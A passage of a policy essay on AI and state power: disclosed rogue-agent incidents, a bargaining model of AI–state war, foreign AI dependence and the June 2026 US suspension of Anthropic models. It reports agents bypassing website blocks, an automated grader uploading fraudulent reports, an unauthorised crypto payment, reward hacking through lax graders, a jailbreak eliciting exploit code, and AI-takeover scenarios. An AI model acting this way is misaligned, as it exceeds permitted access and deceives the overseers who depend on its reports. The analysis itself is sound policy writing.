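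*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government website that had at first blocked it. The question of whether this was ethical appeared several times in the model's written reasoning, and each time the model carried on. Another AI model, which graded the work, marked some of the resulting answers as correct. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thinks this kind of grading helps explain such behaviour, because a grader that doesn't detect cheating rewards it, and training then makes the cheating more likely.

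These incidents show that agents with ordinary research tasks will sometimes break rules to finish them, and that a leading company can fail to notice for months. They don't show that the agents wanted power, or that any government lost control of a decision. Most of the data on the American sites was open to anyone. But an agent this persistent in pursuing school statistics might be just as persistent on a task that required secret information.

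OpenAI could still restrain its models. It has since blocked them from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. But Görgen notes that the company admitted to another intrusion on 20 September, weeks after announcing new safeguards. On 6 October, one of its automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation, which is especially worrying for anyone who plans to use AI to supervise other AI.

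Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. The framework is voluntary, and the six incidents released with it did not include the Australian one. The commitment AI companies signed at the White House that month does not require them to report to any public authority either.

More capable models may be harder to control. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that misalignment can emerge from training without any enemy's involvement and may get worse as systems improve. Axios, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to Axios, many employees no longer believe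 the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. The Axios report relies on what insiders say, so it is weaker evidence than a published test. But to check it, a government would need access to the internal models, because it can't learn much about them from the public versions.

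### Would an AI and a state fight or settle?

If an AI system with its own goals became powerful enough to threaten a state, the two might still avoid violence. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein examines this possibility with the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to explain why states fight. He considers AI that has roughly human-level power, can plan strategically and has goals that conflict with people's.

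In the model, an AI and a state divide a pot of resources. War destroys a share *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI's chance of winning is *p*, it can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from a war, and the state can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Together they expect only 1 − *d*, so a peaceful deal leaves an extra *d* for them to share. Some deal is always better for both than fighting, provided they agree about *p* and each can trust the other to keep its word.

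They may not agree about *p*. Suppose the pot is 100 and a war would destroy 20:

| AI's estimate of its chance of winning | State's estimate of the AI's chance | Least the AI would accept | Least the state would accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40 | 40 | Yes, with 20 to spare |
| 60% | 40% | 48 | 48 | Yes, with 4 to spare |
| 70% | 30% | 56 | 56 | No, they want 112 in total |

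Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree widely about each side's chance of winning a war between them. Nobody has fought such a war before, scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of victory, and either side might bluff. Many people may also put AI's chance of winning at zero because they assume it could only ever be a servant.

A state will find it hard to trust a peace deal with an AI that keeps improving. Suppose the two have 100 to divide this year and 100 next year, that a war would reduce each year's total to 80, and that the AI's chance of winning will rise from 10% this year to 90% next year. If the state fights now, it can expect 90% of 80 in each year, or 144 in total. If it makes peace, it can get at most 100 this year and 28 next year, or 128 in total, because by then the AI could expect 72 from a war and would accept no less. The state does better by attacking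 now. The AI could promise to take less next year, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. If its chance of winning rose only to 40%, peace could bring the state up to 168, and a deal would be possible. Sudden jumps in AI's abilities are therefore more dangerous than slow growth.

Some concessions would change who is stronger. An AI that accepted an off switch, for example, would be weaker in every later negotiation.

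A war between humans and an AI might also be harder to limit once it began. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each side has cities to lose. An AI might have no cities or civilians of its own, and its data centres might be located in human cities.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI's abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and making peace more profitable through trade. In earlier work, he and Peter Salib proposed giving AI systems property and contract rights. Goldstein also considers letting AI take part in democratic institutions or giving it its own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Either might prevent a war, but a state that shared its votes or land with AI would give up some of its authority by agreement.

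The model applies only to AI within a certain range of power. Goldstein accepts that a much weaker AI would pose little risk and that a much stronger one would have no need to bargain. AI might not stay within that range for long. At the pace METR estimated in November, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year. The model also assumes an AI with lasting goals of its own, but the agents that probed government websites seem only to have been trying to finish their tasks.

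### Ruling through other people

An AI system could not be a state by Weber's definition, because it has no territory, no soldiers and no population that believes in its right to rule. It runs in data centres, which need electricity and which police can enter.

An AI system might not need to be a state to hold power if it could act through people and institutions that already have force and legitimacy. From 1603 to 1868, the Tokugawa shoguns governed Japan while the emperors in Kyoto kept the higher title and formally appointed them. An AI system that wrote a government's orders could rely on the government's legitimacy in a similar way, because soldiers would obey orders that a minister had signed.

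In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch argues that states are creating this threat themselves by building AI into their basic functions for efficiency and growth. He thinks the law can't restrain these systems. Law works by telling legal persons what they may do and punishing them if they disobey, but an AI system is not a legal person and doesn't fear punishment. He expects authoritarian states to be just as vulnerable as democracies.

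He is right that nobody can put a model in prison, but courts can punish the company that runs it. A legal advocacy group has already sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over the Hugging Face attack. His argument is stronger for AI agents that run on decentralised networks and control their own money, because there may be no company to sue. Such agents could also pay people to do physical work for them. In a test in June, an OpenAI model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, after reasoning that it could use the wallet because the details were public. That single payment does not show that an agent could hire a workforce.

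An AI system that governs in the name of human officials could lose power if those officials reclaim their authority. In Japan in 1868, the shogun's opponents took power in the emperor's name, and people accepted the new government partly because the emperor's title still meant something. Officials who had been signing an AI system's orders could refuse to continue, as the KGB's Alpha Group refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991. Refusing would be much easier if their offices could still work without the system. When the hacking group Conti disabled Costa Rica's customs system in 2022, officials were able to go back to paper forms because staff still knew how to process them.

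## Countries that rely on foreign AI

A government whose staff can no longer work without AI depends on its AI supplier, which in most countries is foreign. AI could therefore leave one or two states stronger than ever while most others lose some of their independence. Whether AI weakens the state may differ between the United States and countries such as Canada or South Korea.

### Who has the models and the compute

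Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws partly on customs records, 72% of the compute added since 2022 went there, about 10% went to China, and the remaining 18% or so went to all other countries combined. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) puts the European Union's share below 5%. Europe controls even less than that, because five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and some of their data centres are in Europe.

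Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, Canada and France. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, estimated in spring 2026 that China's DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

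Stanford HAI also reports that the top American model led by just 2.7% in March 2026, but a small difference in test scores can mean a large difference in what a model can do. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated, a model seven months behind can handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

China is stronger in models than in chips. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese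 models' lag could grow to nine months. The United States isn't self-sufficient either, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

### How a customer becomes dependent

Suppose a tax ministry buys a foreign model because it is better and cheaper than the local one. The ministry rebuilds its software around the model and stops training junior inspectors. The local AI company loses what might have been its biggest customer, so it raises less money and its engineers leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Five years later, the ministry can't easily switch to a local supplier or go back to doing the work by hand. The model supplier's government may never need to threaten anyone, because ministers will hesitate to offend it.

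Local alternatives don't always decline in this way. Britain lost control of its leading AI company when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, but fear of dependence has probably helped the French company Mistral. By June 2026, Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of $23.2 billion, although its models lagged behind American ones.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why such dependence gives some governments much more power than others. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the hub that everyone else uses. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut people off from it (the "chokepoint effect"), but only if it has the domestic laws and institutions to do so.

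One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries banks' messages about international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under European law and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

The American government has similar authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company that runs a model for foreign customers can also learn a lot about them, as Anthropic showed when it described the phone-tracking system a consultant had built for Mali's intelligence service. For now, AI companies are weaker hubs than SWIFT, because most users of an AI model can switch to a similar one, while banks have few other ways to send payment messages around the world. Switching would help them much less if one country's models moved far ahead.

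### The June 2026 suspension from abroad

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

British hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly lost access to Fable 5, according to a member of parliament quoted in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Mythos 5, which is better at finding security flaws, had gone only to selected organisations. Those in South Korea included the government's internet security agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics, which all lost access within weeks of getting it (The Korea Times, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models*, 2026). Asia Business Daily's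 *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum* reports that this disrupted South Korea's work on defending against cyberattacks.

The suspension was only a mild test of dependence on foreign AI, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and hardly anyone could have built a hospital system or a tax office around it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says all its other models stayed available.

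The events that followed are better evidence of unequal power. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 went back first to a set of American organisations, after government approval on 26 June, while the company was still discussing access for foreign partners. In mid-July, big British banks still had no date for getting Mythos, according to Seers's *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. The few banks in Britain that had it were mainly branches of American banks.

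British banks lacked access to Mythos even before the June order. In May, the governor of the Bank of England said Anthropic was willing to share the model but the matter was caught up in a process with the American administration, according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. Slow approval can evidently keep foreign customers out without a formal ban.

In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared a wider turn towards protectionism. But nobody had confirmed why Anthropic withheld access, and OpenAI had recently let the institute test GPT-6 Astra.

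Many European politicians called the June order a "kill switch". Christakis, a law professor, disputes this in his commentary *The Anthropic episode*. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. They then used export controls, which apply to foreigners, because no other legal tool was as quick. He is probably right that nobody was targeting Europe. But a hospital that loses its software has the same problem whether or not anyone meant to harm it, and Christakis accepts that Europe's dependence is real.

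### What other governments did

Politicians who agree on little else reacted similarly. In France, Jordan Bardella on the far right urged support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left spoke of a "digital colony". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared reliance on a few AI models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis. According to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*, he said nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this".

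Policy changed less than the speeches did. The European Commission had published its plan for technological sovereignty on 3 June, nine days before the order, and South Korea was already paying for a national AI model. In July, Britain's finance ministry published a plan for AI in banking. The two advisers who had worked on its recommendations called for British models, links with French and Chinese AI companies, and financial regulation of the AI companies that banks depend on.

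Switching to another American company offers limited protection. When European banks couldn't get Mythos in the spring, OpenAI offered them GPT-5.5, according to Payment Expert (2026). But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government later asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

### Four ways to depend less

A country could try to own everything it needs for AI, but almost none could afford to. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty over AI as a matter of degree, with four parts: data, compute, models and norms. By norms they mean how well the AI fits local languages, values and cultural priorities. They score each part from 0 to 1, and calculate control over models, up to a maximum of 1, roughly as follows:

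*control over models = effect of spending on models + θ × data × compute*

Here θ measures how much data and compute reinforce each other. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a country with even scores gets a larger product than one with the same total split unevenly. A country that scores 0.8 on data and 0.2 on compute gets 0.16, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25.

Their overall score is less convincing because it is a weighted sum of the four parts. A country with excellent data and well-chosen norms could score fairly well with no compute, even though a foreign supplier could still cut it off.

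Governments mostly combine four responses:

| Response | Cost | What it restores | What remains foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build national models** | About $1.1 billion for India's programme, including compute | Control over languages, values and updates | Chips, and usually the strongest abilities |
| **Own data centres** | Several billion euros for each of the EU's planned large centres | Control over data and over who can use the machines | Chips, and often the models |
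| **Run open-weight models** | Free or cheap to obtain, but users need compute | Service that no supplier can withdraw | Training choices and future versions |
| **Pool with allies** | Shared among members | Scale and bargaining power | Whatever the other members supply |

The IndiaAI Mission funds public compute and supports companies such as Sarvam AI, which builds models for Indian languages. Singh and Sengupta find that India has made progress on data, compute and norms but is weaker on models. The mission's whole budget would not pay for one of the EU's planned centres. The money may be enough to build a model that explains Indian law in Tamil, but it won't produce a rival to Mythos.

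South Korea released more notable models in 2025 than any country except the United States and China. Even so, Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor quoted by The Korea Times, thinks replacing the leading models will be extremely difficult. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University suggests that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match American ones. This makes sense for schools and tax offices but less so for cyber defence, because attackers with a stronger model could find flaws that the defenders' model missed.

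The EU plans to put more money into data centres, including several AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres. The European Commission's June plan aims for about €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. Nolan reports that the Commission had not yet confirmed where the money would come from. One of the Commission's proposed laws would triple the EU's data centre capacity over five to seven years.

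Tripling capacity may only keep Europe's share of the world's compute steady. The world's AI compute has more than tripled each year since 2022. Even if it only doubled each year from now on, Europe would need 16 times its present compute in four years to keep its share, and about 48 times to triple it. Better chips will let the new buildings provide more compute, but probably not enough to raise Europe's share much. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 5% of the world's compute in 2031.

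The location of a data centre matters less than who owns it and what runs on it. German police can reach an American company's data centre in Germany, but the company also has to obey American orders. Under the EU proposals, only about 10% of public cloud contracts would include a strong European sovereignty standard. A government that owned its machines would still need foreign chips, though its existing chips would keep working if new ones were banned.

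Open-weight models suit governments that own data centres, because no one can withdraw a model they have already downloaded. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed models on average, according to Epoch AI. Most of the strongest are Chinese. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

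Relying on Chinese models is also risky, because China's government could stop companies from publishing new ones, and a model could contain hidden behaviour that ordinary testing doesn't find. Chinese models are also a poor substitute for Mythos in particular. A joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found China's Kimi K3 significantly below the frontier on hacking tasks. Still, for a government that mainly fears suddenly losing service, a model downloaded to its own machines is the cheapest protection available.

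After the June order, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool compute with middle powers such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Countries outside the United States and China together have about 18% of the world's compute, nearly twice China's share, though American companies own much of that 18%. The United States is courting the same countries, and its technology alliance, Pax Silica, already includes Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and India.

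Lindsay Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, doubts that middle powers can gain much by joining together, because she thinks private companies already hold the important positions of power. The June suspension is evidence against her view, because one of the world's leading AI companies obeyed an American government order the day it was issued.

Some middle powers have a chokepoint of their own, though most countries have nothing comparable to bargain with. Lim wants South Korea to use its strength in chip manufacturing to secure access to American AI. South Korean companies make much of the advanced memory that AI chips need, so cutting South Korea off could hurt American companies too. Threatening to withhold that memory would be risky, though, since South Korea also relies on the United States for its defence.

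### How importing AI differs from importing weapons or gas

States have long imported weapons, energy and software and remained sovereign. In *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026), Ross Douthat argues that Washington could end up holding the "on-off switch" for other economies, but he accepts that ordinary trade, Europe's other technologies and open models might keep the danger small.

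This objection has considerable historical support. In 2021 Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports. When Russia cut supplies the following year, Germany used stored gas, bought more elsewhere at great expense and kept arming Ukraine. Iran bought F-14 fighters from the United States before its 1979 revolution. The United States then stopped selling it spare parts, but Iran kept some of the planes flying for more than forty years.

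Germany had stored gas and could find other sellers, and Iran already had the planes. A country that uses a frontier model over the internet has no copy of it to fall back on if access is cut off. It can switch to another provider, but the alternatives may be worse or subject to the same government as the first. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI with combat aircraft and notes that a country that can't design and build its own will always rely on a foreign partner.

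AI also differs from aircraft and gas because it can directly affect a government's decisions. A model that assesses tax returns or visa applications partly determines the result, and whoever trains it can change how it does so. An Iranian pilot still chose where to fly an American plane, and Russian gas heated a German court without affecting its judgments.

Suppose a tax ministry uses a foreign model to decide a million cases a year, and an update changes one decision in a hundred. That affects 10,000 people. An auditor who rechecked 200 cases at random would expect to find only two of the changed decisions, and they would look like ordinary mistakes. No supplier or government is known to have deliberately altered decisions in this way. But it would be a less visible form of control than cutting off access, and the ministry might never find out. Even an honest supplier could build its own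 country's assumptions into the model, for example about what counts as a suspicious payment.

Foreign AI that carries out government decisions creates a different problem from foreign AI that only assists officials. If a foreign AI agent calculates and pays pensions, suspending the service stops the payments that day, whereas if it only drafts letters for a clerk to check, the letters go out late.

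The objection therefore holds up well when AI helps officials who can still do the job themselves, as in most government use today. It fails when officials can't refuse the system's decisions, find its mistakes or work without it, because a foreign supplier then has some of the authority that should belong to the state. A ministry could test how dependent it has become by switching the system off for a week each year and doing the work by hand or with a downloaded model.

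## How governments take control of technology

The June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers also bound Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable companies, and it obeyed the same day. Anyone who thinks AI will weaken states has to explain why the order worked. Writers have wrongly predicted that nuclear weapons and the internet would end the state. Why they were wrong matters more than how often, because the same reasons may not apply to AI.

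### Herz and the nuclear bomb

In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), the political scientist John Herz argued that people give their loyalty to whatever can protect them. A baron's castle protected the villages around it until cannon could knock down its walls. Kings then defended whole countries with fortresses, and Herz thought this "hard shell" had made the territorial state the basic unit of politics. Bombers could fly over the shell, and nuclear weapons could destroy everyone inside it. Herz concluded that the territorial state was in decline because even the superpowers could no longer protect their people.

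He took much of this back in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968). By then dozens of colonies had become independent, and their leaders wanted borders and armies of their own. Nuclear weapons had proved almost useless for conquest, because using one against another nuclear power was close to suicide. People were also attached to their states for reasons besides safety, such as nationalism and a belief that their government was legitimate.

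Herz was right that states couldn't protect their people from nuclear weapons, and even now no government could stop an all-out nuclear attack. But he wrongly expected people to abandon a state that couldn't protect them, even though nobody else could protect them better. This is mildly reassuring about engineered pandemics, since states might keep their authority even if they couldn't prevent one. Nuclear weapons are no test of Suleyman's fear of small groups, though, because only governments could afford to build them.

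### Barlow and *The Sovereign Individual*

On 8 February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of a digital rights group, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. "You have no sovereignty where we gather," he told the world's governments. He was angry about an American law, signed that day, that made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down that provision the following year, so a branch of government gave Barlow much of the freedom he wanted. He was right that ordinary people would soon be able to publish to the whole world without permission.

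*The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by the investment writer James Dale Davidson and the former Times editor William Rees-Mogg, made a similar argument about money. They expected encryption to let rich people earn and store money where no tax office could find it. Governments would then have to compete for taxpayers, and many large states would run out of money and break up. Davidson and Rees-Mogg foresaw digital cash more than a decade before bitcoin, and the rich have become more mobile. But tax revenue in the OECD's mostly rich member countries still averages about a third of GDP, as it did in the late 1990s.

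Rich people still have to live somewhere, and most of what they own, such as houses and shares, is listed on a register. People usually convert bitcoin into dollars through an exchange, which has a bank account and keeps customer records. Investigators can also follow bitcoin payments on a public ledger. After criminals shut down the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the company paid them 75 bitcoin, and the FBI seized about 64 of that bitcoin within a month.

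### Goldsmith and Wu on the internet

*Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), by the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, explains how governments gained control of a network that was supposed to escape them. One of its main examples is a French case against Yahoo. In 2000 a judge in Paris told the company to keep French users away from its auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo replied that it couldn't tell who was French. Experts advised the judge that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked people for their nationality. The judge threatened fines of 100,000 francs a day, and Yahoo had a French subsidiary that could lose money. In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions.

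Goldsmith and Wu concluded from such cases that when a government can't reach someone abroad, it can usually reach a local intermediary that person needs, such as a bank, an internet provider or a search engine. The government doesn't have to stop everybody, as long as evading the rules is too much trouble for most people. China's internet censorship, which has become much stricter since 2006, relies heavily on companies in this way.

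Their account works less well for software that no company runs. An American court was able to shut down the music-sharing service Napster in 2001 because users found one another through Napster's own servers. People went on sharing music for years with programs that had no central server.

### The mechanism

A simple inequality explains why governments look for chokepoints. Someone who cares only about money will obey a rule if

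*chance of detection × penalty > gain from refusing*

A government can enforce rules more easily at a chokepoint, such as a company that sells a technology, than against each user. If a person who downloads a forbidden file has a one in 10,000 chance of a $5,000 fine, the expected penalty is 50 cents, which won't deter many people. The government can't greatly raise the chance of detection without watching millions of people. But a company with a public address can hardly hide what it sells, so the government only needs a penalty larger than the company's profit from refusing to comply.

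Governments therefore tend to proceed in three steps:

1. Find a person or company that all the users depend on.
2. Threaten that person or company with a fine, arrest or loss of business.
3. Make the arrangement permanent, by requiring a licence or by taking ownership.

The third step saves the government from having to fight over every new order. A government can switch between owning a technology and licensing it. In 1917, when the United States entered the First World War, the navy took over most private radio stations, but Congress later settled for licensing them. In 1946, Congress gave the government a monopoly on the material for nuclear bombs and the plants that made it, then in 1954 allowed private companies to run reactors under licence.

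Frontier AI has several chokepoints:

| Chokepoint | What a government can do | How people might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Block exports and demand sales records | Smuggle them, or train on more of the weaker chips |
| **Data centres** | Inspect them, cut off their power or seize them | Build abroad, or run smaller models on ordinary machines |
| **Staff** | Require security clearances, refuse visas and prosecute leaks | Resign and take their knowledge to another country |
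| **Company offices** | Fine the company, freeze its accounts and arrest its directors | Move the headquarters before a dispute begins |

The United States is unusually strong at all four, though it needs other governments' help to track chips once they leave the country. Most other states control at most one or two.

### The leak

Open-weight models escape most of these controls. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. A government can put pressure on the developer before publication, or on the websites that host the files and the data centres that run them. Once copies circulate outside those services, it has no central distributor to target.

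In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. This was possible because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan think that blocking access to a dangerous ability can delay its spread by a few months at most.

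They may understate the value of chips as a bottleneck, though chips do little to restrict who can copy a model.

The US government has failed to keep control of a technology before. In the 1990s, federal officials treated strong encryption software as a weapon, restricted its export, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court rulings and later presidential decisions removed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The courts may obstruct controls on AI too. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

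### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past those safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. The government learned of their report.

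At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, including Fable 5. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. That evening, Anthropic announced it was switching off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

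Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether older models could do what had alarmed the government. It reported that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack code. If that is right, the order removed an ability that people could easily get elsewhere, including from a company that the Commerce Department doesn't control. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other researchers could check it.

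David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, had written early on that officials hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return, and that they wanted this "to happen as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

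The government approved the models' return in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the order on Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that other agencies considered Fable 5 safe to release, but that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to agree. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale on 1 July. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

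The settlement gave the government a role in Anthropic's future releases that would outlast the order. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its reports on misuse before publishing them, and set aside staff and compute for government research.

### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has fairly regularly sent such letters, which it doesn't publish, to stop chip exports to particular Chinese buyers. This letter was the first to cover all foreigners.

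*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds for these controls. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that requires a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

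Both grounds have weaknesses. The second concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians. The first applies only if the model counts as a controlled technology, and Commerce had never before treated a model itself as one, as opposed to its weights or source code. Anthropic also hadn't sent anyone a copy. Its customers used the model over the internet, and the department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it doesn't have that power yet.

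A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order before a court ruled, so its legality was never settled and officials could use the same method again. These legal doubts did little to weaken the threat, because breaking export control law can mean up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would risk that to test an agency's interpretation of the law.

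### A licence in all but name

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that called for a "voluntary framework" and said it created no licensing requirement. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains how the framework would work. The NSA tests a model's hacking ability by a classified method and decides whether to label it a "covered frontier model". The developer then gives the government the model for 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or specify when everyone else gets the model, so access could stay limited to those partners indefinitely.

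The Anthropic case changed what "voluntary" meant. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress.

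Dario Amodei had reportedly refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and an order followed, so OpenAI had reason to doubt that it was free to refuse. This is only one case, and other companies might be treated differently, since Anthropic was already fighting the administration over military uses of its models. Still, any executive who gets a similar request will remember what happened to Anthropic.

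The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered. When rules are secret, a company can't prepare for a test, a rival can't complain about unequal treatment and a judge can't tell whether officials followed them.

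In Conner's example of how a president could abuse the system, officials decide that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee is not, which gives Republicans a better model before an election. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard to find out.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June order the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that blocking a model just before release doesn't slow development, because the company still has the model and can use it to build the next one. In that respect, the American government has taken control of the sale of frontier AI but not yet of its development.

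Anthropic had said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court hearing would have prevented much of what went wrong in June, but a government that must prove a catastrophe is imminent may often act too late to prevent it.

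### The "morally binding" commitment

On 29 September the same government asked for much less. At the White House, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, give staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems, hire an independent auditor, and set up a board committee to read the results.

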